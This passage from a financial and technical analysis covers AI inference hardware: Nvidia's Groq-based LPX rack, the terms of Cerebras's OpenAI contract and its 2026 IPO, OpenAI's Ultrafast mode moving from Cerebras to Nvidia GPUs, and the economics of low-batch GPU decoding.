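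A rack is a bigger unit than a wafer, so comparing equal amounts of memory is fairer. Eighty-eight LPUs match the 44 GB on a wafer and together read their memory at 13 petabytes a second. That is a little under two thirds of the wafer's rate, but both rates are far higher than any GPU's.

The harder problem is moving data between the chips. On a wafer, partial results travel over wiring in the silicon. In an LPX rack, they have to travel from one chip to another, and the chips must combine their results at each step of the calculation. With so few users in each batch, the messages are tiny, and setting up a transfer can take longer than sending the data. Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chips, addresses this by working out in advance the clock cycles on which each piece of data will leave one LPU and reach the next. The chips therefore do not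 have to check whether a link is free or whether the data has arrived.

Adding LPUs can speed up a single user's answer because an LPX rack splits each layer across many chips. This is one advantage over Cerebras's design, in which extra wafers do not make a single answer faster. Adding chips helps only while splitting the work saves more time than coordination takes.

### What Nvidia announced

Nvidia presented the chip and the rack on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its annual conference. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) gave the release date as the second half of the year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia was aiming for up to 1,500 tokens a second for AI agents that communicate with each other. The LPX seems to have replaced another planned rack, the Rubin CPX, which was meant to process long prompts. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* describes the change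 as a move from that work to speeding up decode, where Cerebras was strong.

Nvidia designed the LPX to work beside the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of its newest GPUs. According to the Nvidia technical post, the GPUs do all of the prefill and share decode with the LPUs. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention relates the new token to earlier ones, so it has to read the user's key-value cache. The feed-forward network then processes the token by itself, using only the model's weights. During decode, the GPUs do the attention and keep the caches in their large HBM, while the LPUs do the feed-forward part. The GPUs and LPUs exchange intermediate results for every token.

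The arrangement eases the memory shortage that Ma and Patterson saw as the fatal weakness of chips relying on SRAM alone, because long conversations no longer take up SRAM, though the weights still do. At one byte each, 2 trillion weights would fill 16 LPX racks (4,096 LPUs) or 46 Cerebras wafers. Nvidia also offers simpler ways to combine the racks. The LPUs can handle all of decode, or run a small model that drafts several tokens for a large model on the GPUs to check.

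Nvidia projected that the two racks together would produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell GPUs, when running a model with 2 trillion weights at 400 tokens a second for each user. GPUs are least efficient at such speeds, so the advantage would be smaller for a slower service. The 35-fold figure also includes the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin. Nvidia's revenue projections better separate that improvement from the contribution of the Groq technology. They were for up to five times as much revenue per megawatt from Vera Rubin alone and up to ten times with the LPX added, which implies that the Groq technology contributes a factor of two.

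On 24 August Nvidia (2026) announced that the LPX was in full production but gave no delivery date. The cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it, and one of the next would be Groq, which would buy racks based on technology it had invented. Downing's October article still described Groq's deployment as a plan.

The August announcement came with the first outside measurement. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, recorded a median of 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with a 100,000-token prompt. Nvidia said this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. But the system was in Nvidia's own data centre, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* pointed out that the test compared a private endpoint with rivals' public services, which were serving customers at the same time. Nvidia's lead may be smaller when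 its system has customers to serve too.

Gemma 4 is also small, with 31 billion weights, so the result leaves the same doubt about large models as Spark did. It also shows again that memory bandwidth is a poor predictor of actual speed. At two bytes a weight, a full rack could in theory read the model about 600,000 times a second, but the measured speed is 0.6% of that.

### Did Nvidia confirm Cerebras's bet or take it over?

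Cerebras had argued for years that GPUs were the wrong chips for fast decode. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* interprets the March announcement as "a clear shift beyond GPU-only inference", and ServeTheHome (2026) also sees the LPU as covering a weak spot in Nvidia's range. On 2 February, Nvidia was still saying that customers chose it for inference because it offered the best performance and total cost at scale. Six weeks later it announced a separate chip for part of that work, which is strong evidence that the demand for fast decode was real.

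Nvidia, however, confirmed only the case for SRAM, not the case for wafer-sized chips. If 256 ordinary chips with a good compiler can match the wafer, Cerebras's most distinctive piece of engineering is worth much less.

In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal (2026) argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" and appeared to have structured the licensing deal to avoid antitrust review. They put Nvidia's share of high-end data centre GPUs at roughly 90%. The licence is non-exclusive, but they thought it would be worth much less to other companies once Groq's key engineers had left. Groq's later decision to fill its cloud with Nvidia's racks supports this view.

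The senators also connected the deal to OpenAI, saying that its talks with Groq ended after Nvidia stepped in and that it then took 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. The first claim rests on one of Reuters' sources. The capacity purchase is less convincingly an effect of the deal, because OpenAI's announcement does not mention Groq and the company would have needed many GPUs anyway. But there was some connection. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would be among the first customers for the Groq-based chip.

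The Groq deal initially helped Cerebras by removing the other start-up OpenAI had been considering. Nvidia's product did not reach full production until late August, by which time Cerebras had been serving Codex users for six months. After that, Nvidia could offer fast decode as an addition to GPUs that customers already owned or had ordered, while Cerebras had to persuade them to take on a second supplier. Nvidia could also compete for OpenAI's fastest work without waiting for the LPX. By October its Blackwell GPUs were running GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

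## What the April 2026 prospectus disclosed

Analysts and reporters judged the OpenAI deal for three months without seeing its terms. On 17 April 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced that it had filed a registration statement, which an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In the final version, the prospectus of 13 May, Cerebras (2026) described the contract, the accompanying loan and warrants, and its 2025 accounts.

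### What each side agreed to

OpenAI's warrant runs until 24 December 2035 at the latest, which suggests that the companies signed their master relationship agreement on 24 December 2025.

Under the agreement, Cerebras must deliver 750 megawatts of inference capacity in tranches from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI must buy it. OpenAI's commitment is "take-or-pay", so it owes the fees whether or not it uses the machines. It starts paying for each tranche on delivery. A tranche runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to up to five, so one that arrives at the end of 2028 could run until the end of 2033.

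OpenAI also reimburses Cerebras for certain data centre costs, such as rent, power, security and building fit-out. Cerebras counts the reimbursements for these "pass-through" costs as revenue, but they add nothing to its profit because it records the same amount as a cost. OpenAI can choose how it takes delivery, and Cerebras warned that the choice could shift revenue between cloud services and hardware.

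OpenAI has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, which Cerebras would deliver by the end of 2030. That would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. The companies also agreed to design future models and future Cerebras hardware together.

Two other terms favour OpenAI. The agreement bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors, which the company's description of its risks calls "certain named competitors". OpenAI can also terminate part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses its delivery dates or if the service fails too often. (For late tranches it can claim service credits, which reduce its monthly fees.)

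The exclusivity term weakens the view, common in January, that the deal would help Cerebras diversify. Few companies could place an order as large as OpenAI's, and some of them compete directly with OpenAI. Cerebras acknowledged that such restrictions could limit its ability to broaden its customer base. It could still sell to some large buyers, and in March 2026 it signed a preliminary agreement with AWS that also has exclusivity terms.

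Cerebras also took on obligations that may outlast OpenAI's. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year lease on a data centre in Canada, with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion. Even if OpenAI used the site for a single tranche extended to the five-year limit, Cerebras would have to find another customer for the remaining five years.

### $10 billion or $20 billion

The prospectus values the deal at more than $20 billion, while Bloomberg and others had reported more than $10 billion in January. Both figures cover the same 750 megawatts and exclude the optional 1.25 gigawatts.

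The simplest explanation is that the January figure was a minimum. "More than $10 billion" is true of a $20 billion contract, and the cost of the machines already implied a price well above $10 billion. The January sources may instead have counted only what OpenAI would pay by the end of 2028. Cerebras's schedule for earning revenue from its signed contracts implies roughly $9 billion from all customers by then, if that revenue is about equal in 2028 and 2029. No source has confirmed either explanation.

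Three years is the delivery period, though Gardizy and Pau reported the higher figure as spending over that time. Each tranche runs for three or four years after delivery, so OpenAI's payments continue into the 2030s.

The higher price changes the estimates made in January. The $20 billion comes to $26.7 million per megawatt, or between $6.7 million and $8.9 million per megawatt for each year of a tranche. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies $13.5 billion for parts, which leaves $6.5 billion for everything else. That is more workable than it looks because OpenAI reimburses data centre costs, at least if the $20 billion does not already include the reimbursements.

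### The loan

In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras $1.0 billion to speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data centre expansion. The loan carries 6% annual interest and matures by the end of 2032. Cerebras repays it in equal instalments over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts.

Cerebras can repay the loan in cash, computing power or hardware, and it owes no interest on any part it repays in computing power or hardware. That makes the loan similar to an advance payment of about 5% of the contract price. Supplying capacity also costs Cerebras less than repaying in cash, as long as it makes a profit on that capacity.

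If the agreement with OpenAI ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole loan balance immediately, and OpenAI can take control of any loan money still in the bank account. Cerebras held $702 million in cash and $407 million in marketable securities at the end of 2025, so repaying $1.0 billion then would have used nearly all of it. The May share sale made immediate repayment much less of a threat.

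### The warrants

Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or $334 in total. The shares carry no votes while OpenAI holds them, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when it sells them. The shares vest, meaning OpenAI earns them, as the two companies meet the conditions in the table. The values in the table are based on $185 per share, the price at which Cerebras sold shares in May.

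| Condition | Shares | Part of the warrant | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | 13% | $0.8 billion |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees | 5,574,171 | 17% | $1.0 billion |
| Agreed delivery dates for capacity, up to 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | 70% | $4.3 billion |
| Total | 33,445,026 | 100% | $6.2 billion |

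OpenAI receives all the warrant shares only if it exercises its full option and buys 2 gigawatts. Those shares would then make up 13.5% of the company, counting only them and the 215.1 million shares outstanding after the May sale.

The market-value test uses the 30-day average share price. With 215.1 million shares outstanding, the company passes $40 billion at about $186 a share, one dollar above the offer price. OpenAI could therefore expect to earn those 5.6 million shares soon after the sale if the price held.

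OpenAI later bought about 4.2% of Cerebras for about $100 in total. That matches the cost of the shares tied to the loan and to market value, which was $100.34 for 10,033,508 shares at $0.00001 each. Those shares were worth $1.9 billion at the May offer price.

### Are supplier and customer financing each other?

One objection to these terms is that the two companies are paying for each other's growth. OpenAI lends Cerebras money, and Cerebras spends it on capacity for OpenAI. OpenAI's fees become Cerebras's revenue, which raises the share price, and OpenAI holds rights to shares that cost it almost nothing. If OpenAI recovers part of the price this way, the $20 billion overstates what it is paying and is weaker evidence of what fast inference is worth.

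OpenAI has to buy computing power to earn 70% of the shares, which are tied to deliveries. It earned another 13% by making a loan that Cerebras must repay. The remaining 17% was tied to market value and required no purchases once the share price was high enough.

The discount can be estimated. Suppose the delivery shares vest in proportion to megawatts, which Cerebras has not confirmed. The committed 750 megawatts would then earn OpenAI 8.8 million of them, or 18.8 million shares including the 10.0 million tied to the loan and market value. Their value depends on the share price:

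- At $82.02, Cerebras's own valuation of a similar share in December 2025, they are worth $1.5 billion, or 8% of a $20 billion contract.
- At the offer price of $185, they are worth $3.5 billion, or 17%.
- At $311.07, the closing price on the first day of trading, they are worth $5.9 billion, or 29%.

When the companies signed, OpenAI got a discount of perhaps 8%, which is not extraordinary for a customer of this size. The rest of the gain came from investors' enthusiasm for Cerebras, which the OpenAI contract did much to create.

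Cash also flows from OpenAI to Cerebras, the reverse of the deals that usually attract this criticism. Nvidia's agreement to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, for example, gives a customer money to spend on Nvidia's chips. Cerebras receives a loan and fees and pays OpenAI in shares, so its own cash cannot be funding OpenAI's orders. Cerebras also deducts the cost of customers' warrants from revenue over time, so the discount they provide does not inflate reported sales.

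The arrangement therefore dilutes other shareholders, though it does not make OpenAI's demand artificial. It also concentrates shareholders' risk, because if OpenAI ended the agreement over late deliveries, Cerebras would lose its largest source of future revenue and might have to repay the loan at the same time. If it then needed to raise money by selling shares, its share price would probably be much lower.

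G42's warrants are harder to defend because they vested in full when Cerebras issued them, so G42 did not have to buy anything more to earn the shares. The first, issued in December 2025, gave G42 the right to buy 1,857,516 shares at one cent each, and Cerebras valued it at $152.4 million. The second, issued in April 2026, covered another 1,655,975 shares. Cerebras will deduct the $152.4 million from revenue as it records related sales, possibly until October 2031. The owner of the Canadian data centre also became a shareholder, buying $15 million of stock when it signed the lease.

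### Altman's interest

Altman had a personal interest in the deal as an early investor in Cerebras, which OpenAI had considered as a partner in 2017. There is little public evidence of how much he owned when the companies signed. The prospectus lists Cerebras's directors, top executives and every holder of more than 5%, and Altman is not among them. His stake could still have been large, because 5% of the company before the sale was worth about $1.7 billion at the offer price.

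Cerebras said it believed the terms of its related-party transactions, which include the OpenAI agreement, were comparable to those of a deal between unconnected parties. Altman's investment gave him a reason to favour Cerebras, but OpenAI's need for speed and the shares it received are enough to explain the deal.

### A profit that came from a cancelled share purchase

Cerebras had revenue of $510.0 million in 2025, up 76%. It reported its first large profit, although its operations lost more money than in 2024.

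| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue | $212.0 million | $358.4 million |
| Cloud and other services revenue | $78.3 million | $151.6 million |
| Gross margin on hardware | 35% | 43% |
| Gross margin on cloud and other services | 61% | 30% |
| Operating loss | $101.4 million | $145.9 million |
| Gain or loss on agreements to sell shares | −$401.3 million | +$363.3 million |
| Net profit or loss | −$481.6 million | +$237.8 million |

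(Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. The margins for the two lines of business are calculated from the revenue and costs in the prospectus.)

The profit came from G42's plan to buy shares, the same plan that had led to the national security review. In May 2024 G42 agreed to buy 22.85 million shares at a fixed price of $14.66. By the end of that year Cerebras valued a share at $30.56, so it was committed to selling each one for $15.90 less than it was worth. Cerebras recorded the total difference, $363.3 million, as a liability. The purchase had not gone ahead by the deadline of 15 April 2025, so Cerebras removed the liability and recorded a gain of the same size, though it received no cash.

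Without that gain, Cerebras would have lost $125.5 million. Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026) also attributes the whole profit to the G42 item. Most of the large 2024 loss was an accounting effect too, because it came from first recording the liability.

Some reports gave a much smaller profit. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) put net income at $87.9 million, the part belonging to holders of common stock. Under accounting rules, the other $150.0 million belonged to holders of preferred shares from the private funding rounds. Both profit figures depend on the same gain.

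Cerebras expected the OpenAI contract to make cloud services a much larger part of its revenue, but the margin on cloud and other services halved in 2025. Revenue in this category nearly doubled, while costs rose to three and a half times their 2024 level as Cerebras added machines and data centres for inference. The category also includes support for systems at customers' own sites, so the margin on inference alone may have been different. Cerebras warned that gross profit would fall in the near term because it had to pay to prepare capacity before earning revenue from it.

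### Still dependent on Abu Dhabi

By the end of 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) had replaced G42, also in Abu Dhabi, as Cerebras's largest customer. MBZUAI supplied 62% of revenue (about $316 million), while G42's share fell from 85% (about $247 million) to 24% (about $122 million). Together they supplied 86%. Cerebras treats them as related parties in its accounts, so they are not fully independent of each other. MBZUAI also owed 78% of the money that customers had yet to pay.

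According to the filing, G42 spent far less than the $1.43 billion it had committed in a May 2024 agreement because Cerebras and G42 agreed in principle to remove the volume commitments during the national security review, and later terminated the agreement.

All other customers together paid about $71 million in 2025, so the well-known customers that Cerebras named that September, such as Meta, paid at most that much. The total excludes OpenAI because Cerebras recorded no revenue from the new agreement that year. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) concluded that Cerebras had still not addressed its dependence on a few customers or its geopolitical risks. The accounts support that conclusion for 2025, although OpenAI's payments would soon reduce the Gulf's share of revenue.

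### How much of the backlog belongs to OpenAI

At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion in signed contracts that it had not yet fulfilled or counted as revenue (its "remaining performance obligations"). This backlog was 48 times its 2025 revenue. The company attributed "a significant amount" of it to OpenAI but did not give an exact share.

If the whole $20 billion contract is in the backlog, OpenAI accounts for at least 81% of it, and all other customers for at most $4.6 billion. The real share may be higher. Cerebras included the data centre costs that OpenAI will reimburse for the first 250 megawatts, and these may come on top of the $20 billion. A $4.6 billion backlog from other customers would also be nine times what they all spent in 2025. (The AWS agreement came later and is not in the total.)

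Cerebras left the reimbursements for the remaining 500 megawatts out of its backlog because it could not estimate them reliably. Its eventual revenue from OpenAI should therefore exceed the amount in the backlog, although the extra revenue will bring no profit.

| Period | Part of the backlog | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 and 2027 | 15% | $3.7 billion |
| 2028 and 2029 | 43% | $10.6 billion |
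| 2030 onwards | 42% | $10.3 billion |

The slow start results from the delivery schedule. At the contract's average price, 250 megawatts bring in $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion in a full year, but a tranche that arrives in the autumn earns only a few months' fees that year. Even so, the backlog implies average revenue of more than $1.8 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, over three and a half times the 2025 level. The forecast assumes that Cerebras delivers on time and that OpenAI can still pay in the 2030s.

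### The share sale in May

Investors accepted those assumptions. On 4 May Cerebras offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026). A week later it raised the offer to 30 million shares at $150 to $160, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Seeks $4.8 Billion in Upsized US IPO* (2026). It sold them at $185, raising $5.55 billion, or about $5.41 billion after fees and expenses.

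Trading began on 14 May at $350. The shares at one point traded at more than double the offer price, according to Nolan and Goldman's *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’ as shares double* (2026). They closed at $311.07, 68% above the offer price. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) called the initial public offering the year's largest. If Cerebras had sold its shares at the closing price, it would have raised another $3.8 billion.

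| | Price per share | Value of the company | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private round, September 2025 | $36.23 | $8.1 billion | 16 |
| Private round, February 2026 | $89.02 | $23 billion | 45 |
| Top of the raised range, 11 May | $160 | $34.4 billion | 67 |
| Offer price, 13 May | $185 | $39.8 billion | 78 |
| First trade, 14 May | $350 | $75.3 billion | 148 |
| First close, 14 May | $311.07 | $66.9 billion | 131 |

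The May values include only the 215.1 million shares outstanding after the sale. The private valuations imply more shares, so they seem to include some options and other rights to shares. Adding all the options, warrants and unvested staff shares listed in the prospectus brings the May total to about 308 million. Using that total, Cerebras was worth roughly $57 billion at the offer price, or 112 times its 2025 revenue.

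Some Cerebras employees had sold shares in a buyback that closed in December 2025, the month of the OpenAI agreement. The company paid them $36.23 a share, the price from the September funding round. In the same month, it valued the shares under G42's warrant at $82.02 each.

The first day's price is also a limited guide to the whole company's value, because buyers were competing for a small supply of shares. Cerebras sold only 14% of its shares, and most existing holders could not sell theirs until later in the year, with the last restrictions ending by November. The closing price valued Cerebras at 2.7 times its backlog, most of which it did not expect to earn until 2028 or later.

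## OpenAI's fastest service runs on Cerebras, then reportedly on Nvidia

On 13 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras's WSE-3 chips at up to 14 times the usual speed. Seven weeks later Nvidia announced that its GPUs were running the Ultrafast mode of a newer OpenAI model, and Cerebras's shares fell by a fifth that week.

### A large model at 750 tokens a second

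OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 output tokens a second. If that is 14 times the speed of Standard, OpenAI's ordinary mode, Standard produces about 54 tokens a second. At those speeds, a 3,000-token answer takes about 56 seconds in Standard and 4 seconds in Ultrafast. Codex-Spark, the small model OpenAI had been running on Cerebras since February, was even faster but did worse at hard tasks.

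OpenAI opened the preview to a select group of business customers and said it would admit more as capacity grew. The trading firm Jane Street was one of the testers. When a system failed, OpenAI's own engineers used the service to read logs and test possible causes while the fault was still developing. OpenAI's researchers, who often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, expected to fit several rounds into one working day.

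The announcement gave no price. The next fastest option for the same model was Fast mode, which was up to 2.5 times as fast as Standard. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists Fast mode at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

According to Cerebras, Ultrafast used the same weights as the standard service, at the same numerical precision and with the same reasoning settings. A distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate the original) or one with rounded weights would have fit more easily in the wafer's limited memory, but might have given worse answers.

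### How the model fits on the wafers

GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras splits the model by layers across several wafers and passes intermediate results between them. OpenAI has not published the model's size.

Suppose the model has a trillion weights of one byte each. Twenty-five wafers have 1,100 GB of SRAM in total, enough for the weights and 100 GB of users' caches. At 750 tokens a second, each token must pass through all 25 wafers in 1,333 microseconds, or about 53 microseconds per wafer.

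The transfers take up little of that time. In its analysis of the newer CS-4 system, SemiAnalysis puts the CS-3's external bandwidth at 1.2 terabits a second, or 150 GB a second. At that rate, an intermediate result of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each would take 0.13 microseconds to send. Network delays add more, but even if each transfer took five microseconds, 25 transfers would use less than a tenth of the time available.

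Splitting the model this way also lets the wafers serve several users at once. Each wafer spends 53 microseconds on its part of one user's token, then can work on other users' tokens until that user's next token arrives. With 25 wafers, 25 users can each get 750 tokens a second, whereas a single user would leave 24 of the wafers idle at any moment.

Sol is much better evidence for Cerebras than Spark was, because it shows that a leading model can run quickly with all its weights in SRAM. Ma and Patterson had called chips that rely on SRAM alone insufficient. That now looks too strong as a claim about what is technically possible, but their objection still applies to cost. The CS-4 runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed with the same 44 GB of SRAM, so the next, larger model will need as many CS-4s as it would have needed older systems.

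### Faster tokens and faster tasks

Er reported that Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, with comparable accuracy. Cerebras ran both tests itself. The result also reflects how much each model writes before answering, since longer reasoning takes more time on any chip. Er also reported that Ultrafast produces tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5. In that comparison, only the rival models' speeds came from Artificial Analysis.

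Comparing Sol on Ultrafast with Sol on Standard is more informative. Cerebras found that Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast on a sample of GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal and financial documents, and 6.9 times as fast on matched questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Cerebras compared only work of matching quality on GDP-Val and only successful answers on Humanity's Last Exam, so the figures measure speed and are weak evidence that quality never differs.

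Both are well short of 14, because an agent also spends time on things that faster decode doesn't help, such as running tests or searching files. If decode was exactly 14 times faster and the GDP-Val tasks finished 5.6 times faster, decode had taken up 88.5% of the original time and everything else 11.5%:

1 ÷ (0.115 + 0.885 ÷ 14) = 5.6

After the speed-up, everything other than decode accounts for almost two thirds of the remaining time. Even a chip that decoded instantly would finish these tasks at most 8.7 times as fast. By the same formula, a chip that made decode 8 times faster would finish them 4.4 times as fast. It would have a little over half of Cerebras's gain in token speed but would complete tasks at almost four fifths of Cerebras's pace. A GPU can therefore compete for agents' work without matching the wafer's speed, although the full difference remains for a spoken conversation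 or a single long answer.

### The reports of late September

On 29 September, SemiAnalysis reported that the Ultrafast mode of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on Nvidia GPUs at low batch size, meaning that only a few users shared each group of GPUs.

Two days later, Harris announced on Nvidia's blog that Blackwell GPUs ran the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the new family, at up to eight times its standard speed. The post quotes two senior OpenAI staff, so there is little doubt that Astra's Ultrafast mode ran on Nvidia hardware. Harris does not mention GPT-6.1 Sol, and the only evidence that it also ran on Nvidia hardware comes from press and analysts' reports.

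The news surprised investors. As late as 25 September, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn had carried a report that OpenAI was preparing a $500 subscription with its fastest services, possibly on Cerebras hardware. *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* (杨, 2026), a later Wallstreetcn article that draws on CNBC, attributes the 20% fall in Cerebras's shares to OpenAI's choice of Nvidia for GPT-6.1 Sol. The shares fell to their lowest since the company listed in May.

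Altman replied on X on Friday 2 October, calling Cerebras a close partner and writing that the two companies were working together in depth at the frontier of speed. According to 杨, he did not deny the report about GPT-6.1 Sol or say whether any GPT-6 model would move to Cerebras. The following Monday, Cerebras's shares rose by more than 10% at one point, which still left them about 12% below their price before the fall.

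Analysts at Citi thought it was too early to draw strong conclusions from the choice. They expected the leading AI labs to launch new models on internal hardware first and move them later to outside clouds such as Cerebras's. They did not change their revenue forecasts for Cerebras up to 2028.

The forecast is easy to defend, because OpenAI has to pay for the capacity Cerebras delivers even if it goes unused. Those fees don't depend on which model runs on which chip. But that choice could strongly affect OpenAI's later decisions, such as whether to take up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts or to extend a tranche beyond its first three or four years.

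Citi's explanation for the choice of Nvidia is plausible but probably incomplete. Cerebras already had GPT-5.6 Sol running well enough to test on 10 July, five weeks before the preview, and OpenAI then admitted only a few customers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, Ultrafast is available to every user of Astra. A shortage of working Cerebras machines would explain that difference, and Cerebras was late in opening data centre capacity in 2026. The new models may also be expensive to fit into SRAM, or OpenAI may have found GPUs good enough, and these reasons could all apply at once.

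In late November, OpenAI's guide still listed Ultrafast for both Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol without naming the hardware. In Ultrafast mode, customers can keep their data in the United States or the European Union with GPT-6.1 Sol, but only in the United States with Astra. This suggests OpenAI runs the two services in partly different places, but it doesn't show which chips they use.

### How a GPU can be fast for a few users

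Serving fewer users at once makes each token more expensive, but on a GPU it also gives each user a faster answer.

Take eight B200 GPUs, which together read 64 terabytes a second from their HBM. Suppose that the model has to read 50 GB of weights in each step, and that each user's context, the cache of earlier tokens, takes up another 2 GB. In each step the GPUs read the weights once and every user's context, and each user gets one token, so:

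speed per user = 64,000 ÷ (50 + 2 × number of users)

| Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per token (64 users = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 GB | 1,231 | 1,231 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 66 GB | 970 | 7,758 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 178 GB | 360 | 23,011 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 562 GB | 114 | 29,153 | 0.8 |

The eight GPUs cost the same to run in every row, so the cost per token falls as the total number of tokens per second rises. With one user, each token costs about 19 times as much as with 64 users, but the answer arrives only 3.4 times as fast.

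Most of that penalty disappears with a few more users. With eight users, each gets 79% of the single user's speed, and the machine produces more than six times as many tokens. So a "low batch size" can be a sensible way to run a premium service, though a batch of one is wasteful. Beyond 64 users, adding more saves little, because reading the contexts takes up most of the time.

The example counts only the time spent reading memory, not arithmetic, prefill or the delays when GPUs exchange results. It also assumes that the batch is always full and that all users need the same 50 GB of weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens use different parts of the model, so a larger batch has to read more weights and saves less than the table suggests. Some programs draft several tokens at once and check them together, which can raise the speed above these ceilings.

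### What GPUs achieve in practice

In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) of SemiAnalysis found that real GPUs fall far short of such ceilings. They calculated that GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, must read 21 GB of weights to generate each token when stored at four bits a weight. At that size, eight B200s could in theory produce up to 3,047 tokens a second for one user. The fastest result in their tests with ordinary software was 256 tokens a second, on newer GPUs.

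The time is lost to delays between steps. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each has to start, finish and write its intermediate results to HBM before the next can begin. With a large batch, each kernel has enough work that these delays hardly matter, but with one user they take up much of the time. Faster memory doesn't remove them. Shan and colleagues note that each generation of GPUs reads two to three times as much data per second as the one before, but the wait for the first byte has not improved.

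They tested a remedy called TileRT, software that runs all of decode as one continuous program on the GPUs. Some parts of each chip fetch data while others calculate or communicate, and one of the eight GPUs can do a different job from the other seven. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, TileRT reached 494 tokens a second on eight B200s. With 8,000-token prompts it reached 340, compared with 181 for the best ordinary software. TileRT used eight-bit weights, which require the GPUs to read twice as much data as four-bit weights would.

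Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast services that use TileRT. But TileRT can handle only one request at a time on each group of GPUs, and it supports very few models because engineers have to rework much of the program for each new model design. Shan and colleagues point out that makers of specialised chips have the same difficulty with their compilers.

OpenAI has not said that it uses TileRT. It got its own speed-up partly by having AI do this sort of engineering. Uday Ruddarraju, its chief technology officer for computing, told Nvidia, "We used our internal models to optimize inference on NVIDIA GPUs." Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, said that Astra can write fast kernels for Nvidia's hardware. If models can do this reliably, the shortage of people who can write such software will be less of an obstacle to fast GPU services, though it is now one of the main ones. Cerebras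 could in principle use models in the same way, but OpenAI's staff credited Nvidia's tools and documentation with making OpenAI's models good at programming GPUs.

Outside measurements cover the slower modes of Astra. Vercel, a cloud company that passes developers' requests on to AI providers, publishes the median speed of the traffic it handles. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* shows 47 tokens a second in Standard mode, and its page for Fast mode shows 84. If Nvidia's multiple of eight is relative to Standard mode, Astra Ultrafast produces up to about 376 tokens a second.

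| Service or test | Hardware | Tokens a second for one user | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras WSE-3 | up to 750 | OpenAI and Cerebras |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Nvidia Blackwell | up to about 376 | eight times Vercel's Standard figure |
| GPT-6 Astra Fast | unknown | 84 | Vercel |
| GPT-6 Astra Standard | unknown | 47 | Vercel |
| GLM-5.1 with TileRT | eight Nvidia B200s | 340 to 494 | Shan and colleagues |

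The figure of 376 for Astra is close to what SemiAnalysis measured with TileRT on a different model, so Nvidia's claim is believable. On these numbers Cerebras is about twice as fast, but the models differ, and Astra may well be larger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would explain some of the gap.

### What the speed costs

Both kinds of chip can deliver several hundred tokens a second, so a buyer needs to know which is cheaper for the same model at the same speed. OpenAI could answer that but has not published the figures.

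SemiAnalysis's tests show that the cost per token on GPUs rises steeply with speed. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, which made each token roughly 30 times as expensive. Better software reduces this loss of output. In the tests with 8,000-token prompts, TileRT gave its one user 340 tokens a second and processed a total of 160 tokens a second per GPU. An ordinary program serving 12 users on newer GPUs gave each user 154 tokens a second and processed 240 per GPU. TileRT was more than twice as fast for the user but processed a third fewer tokens per GPU.

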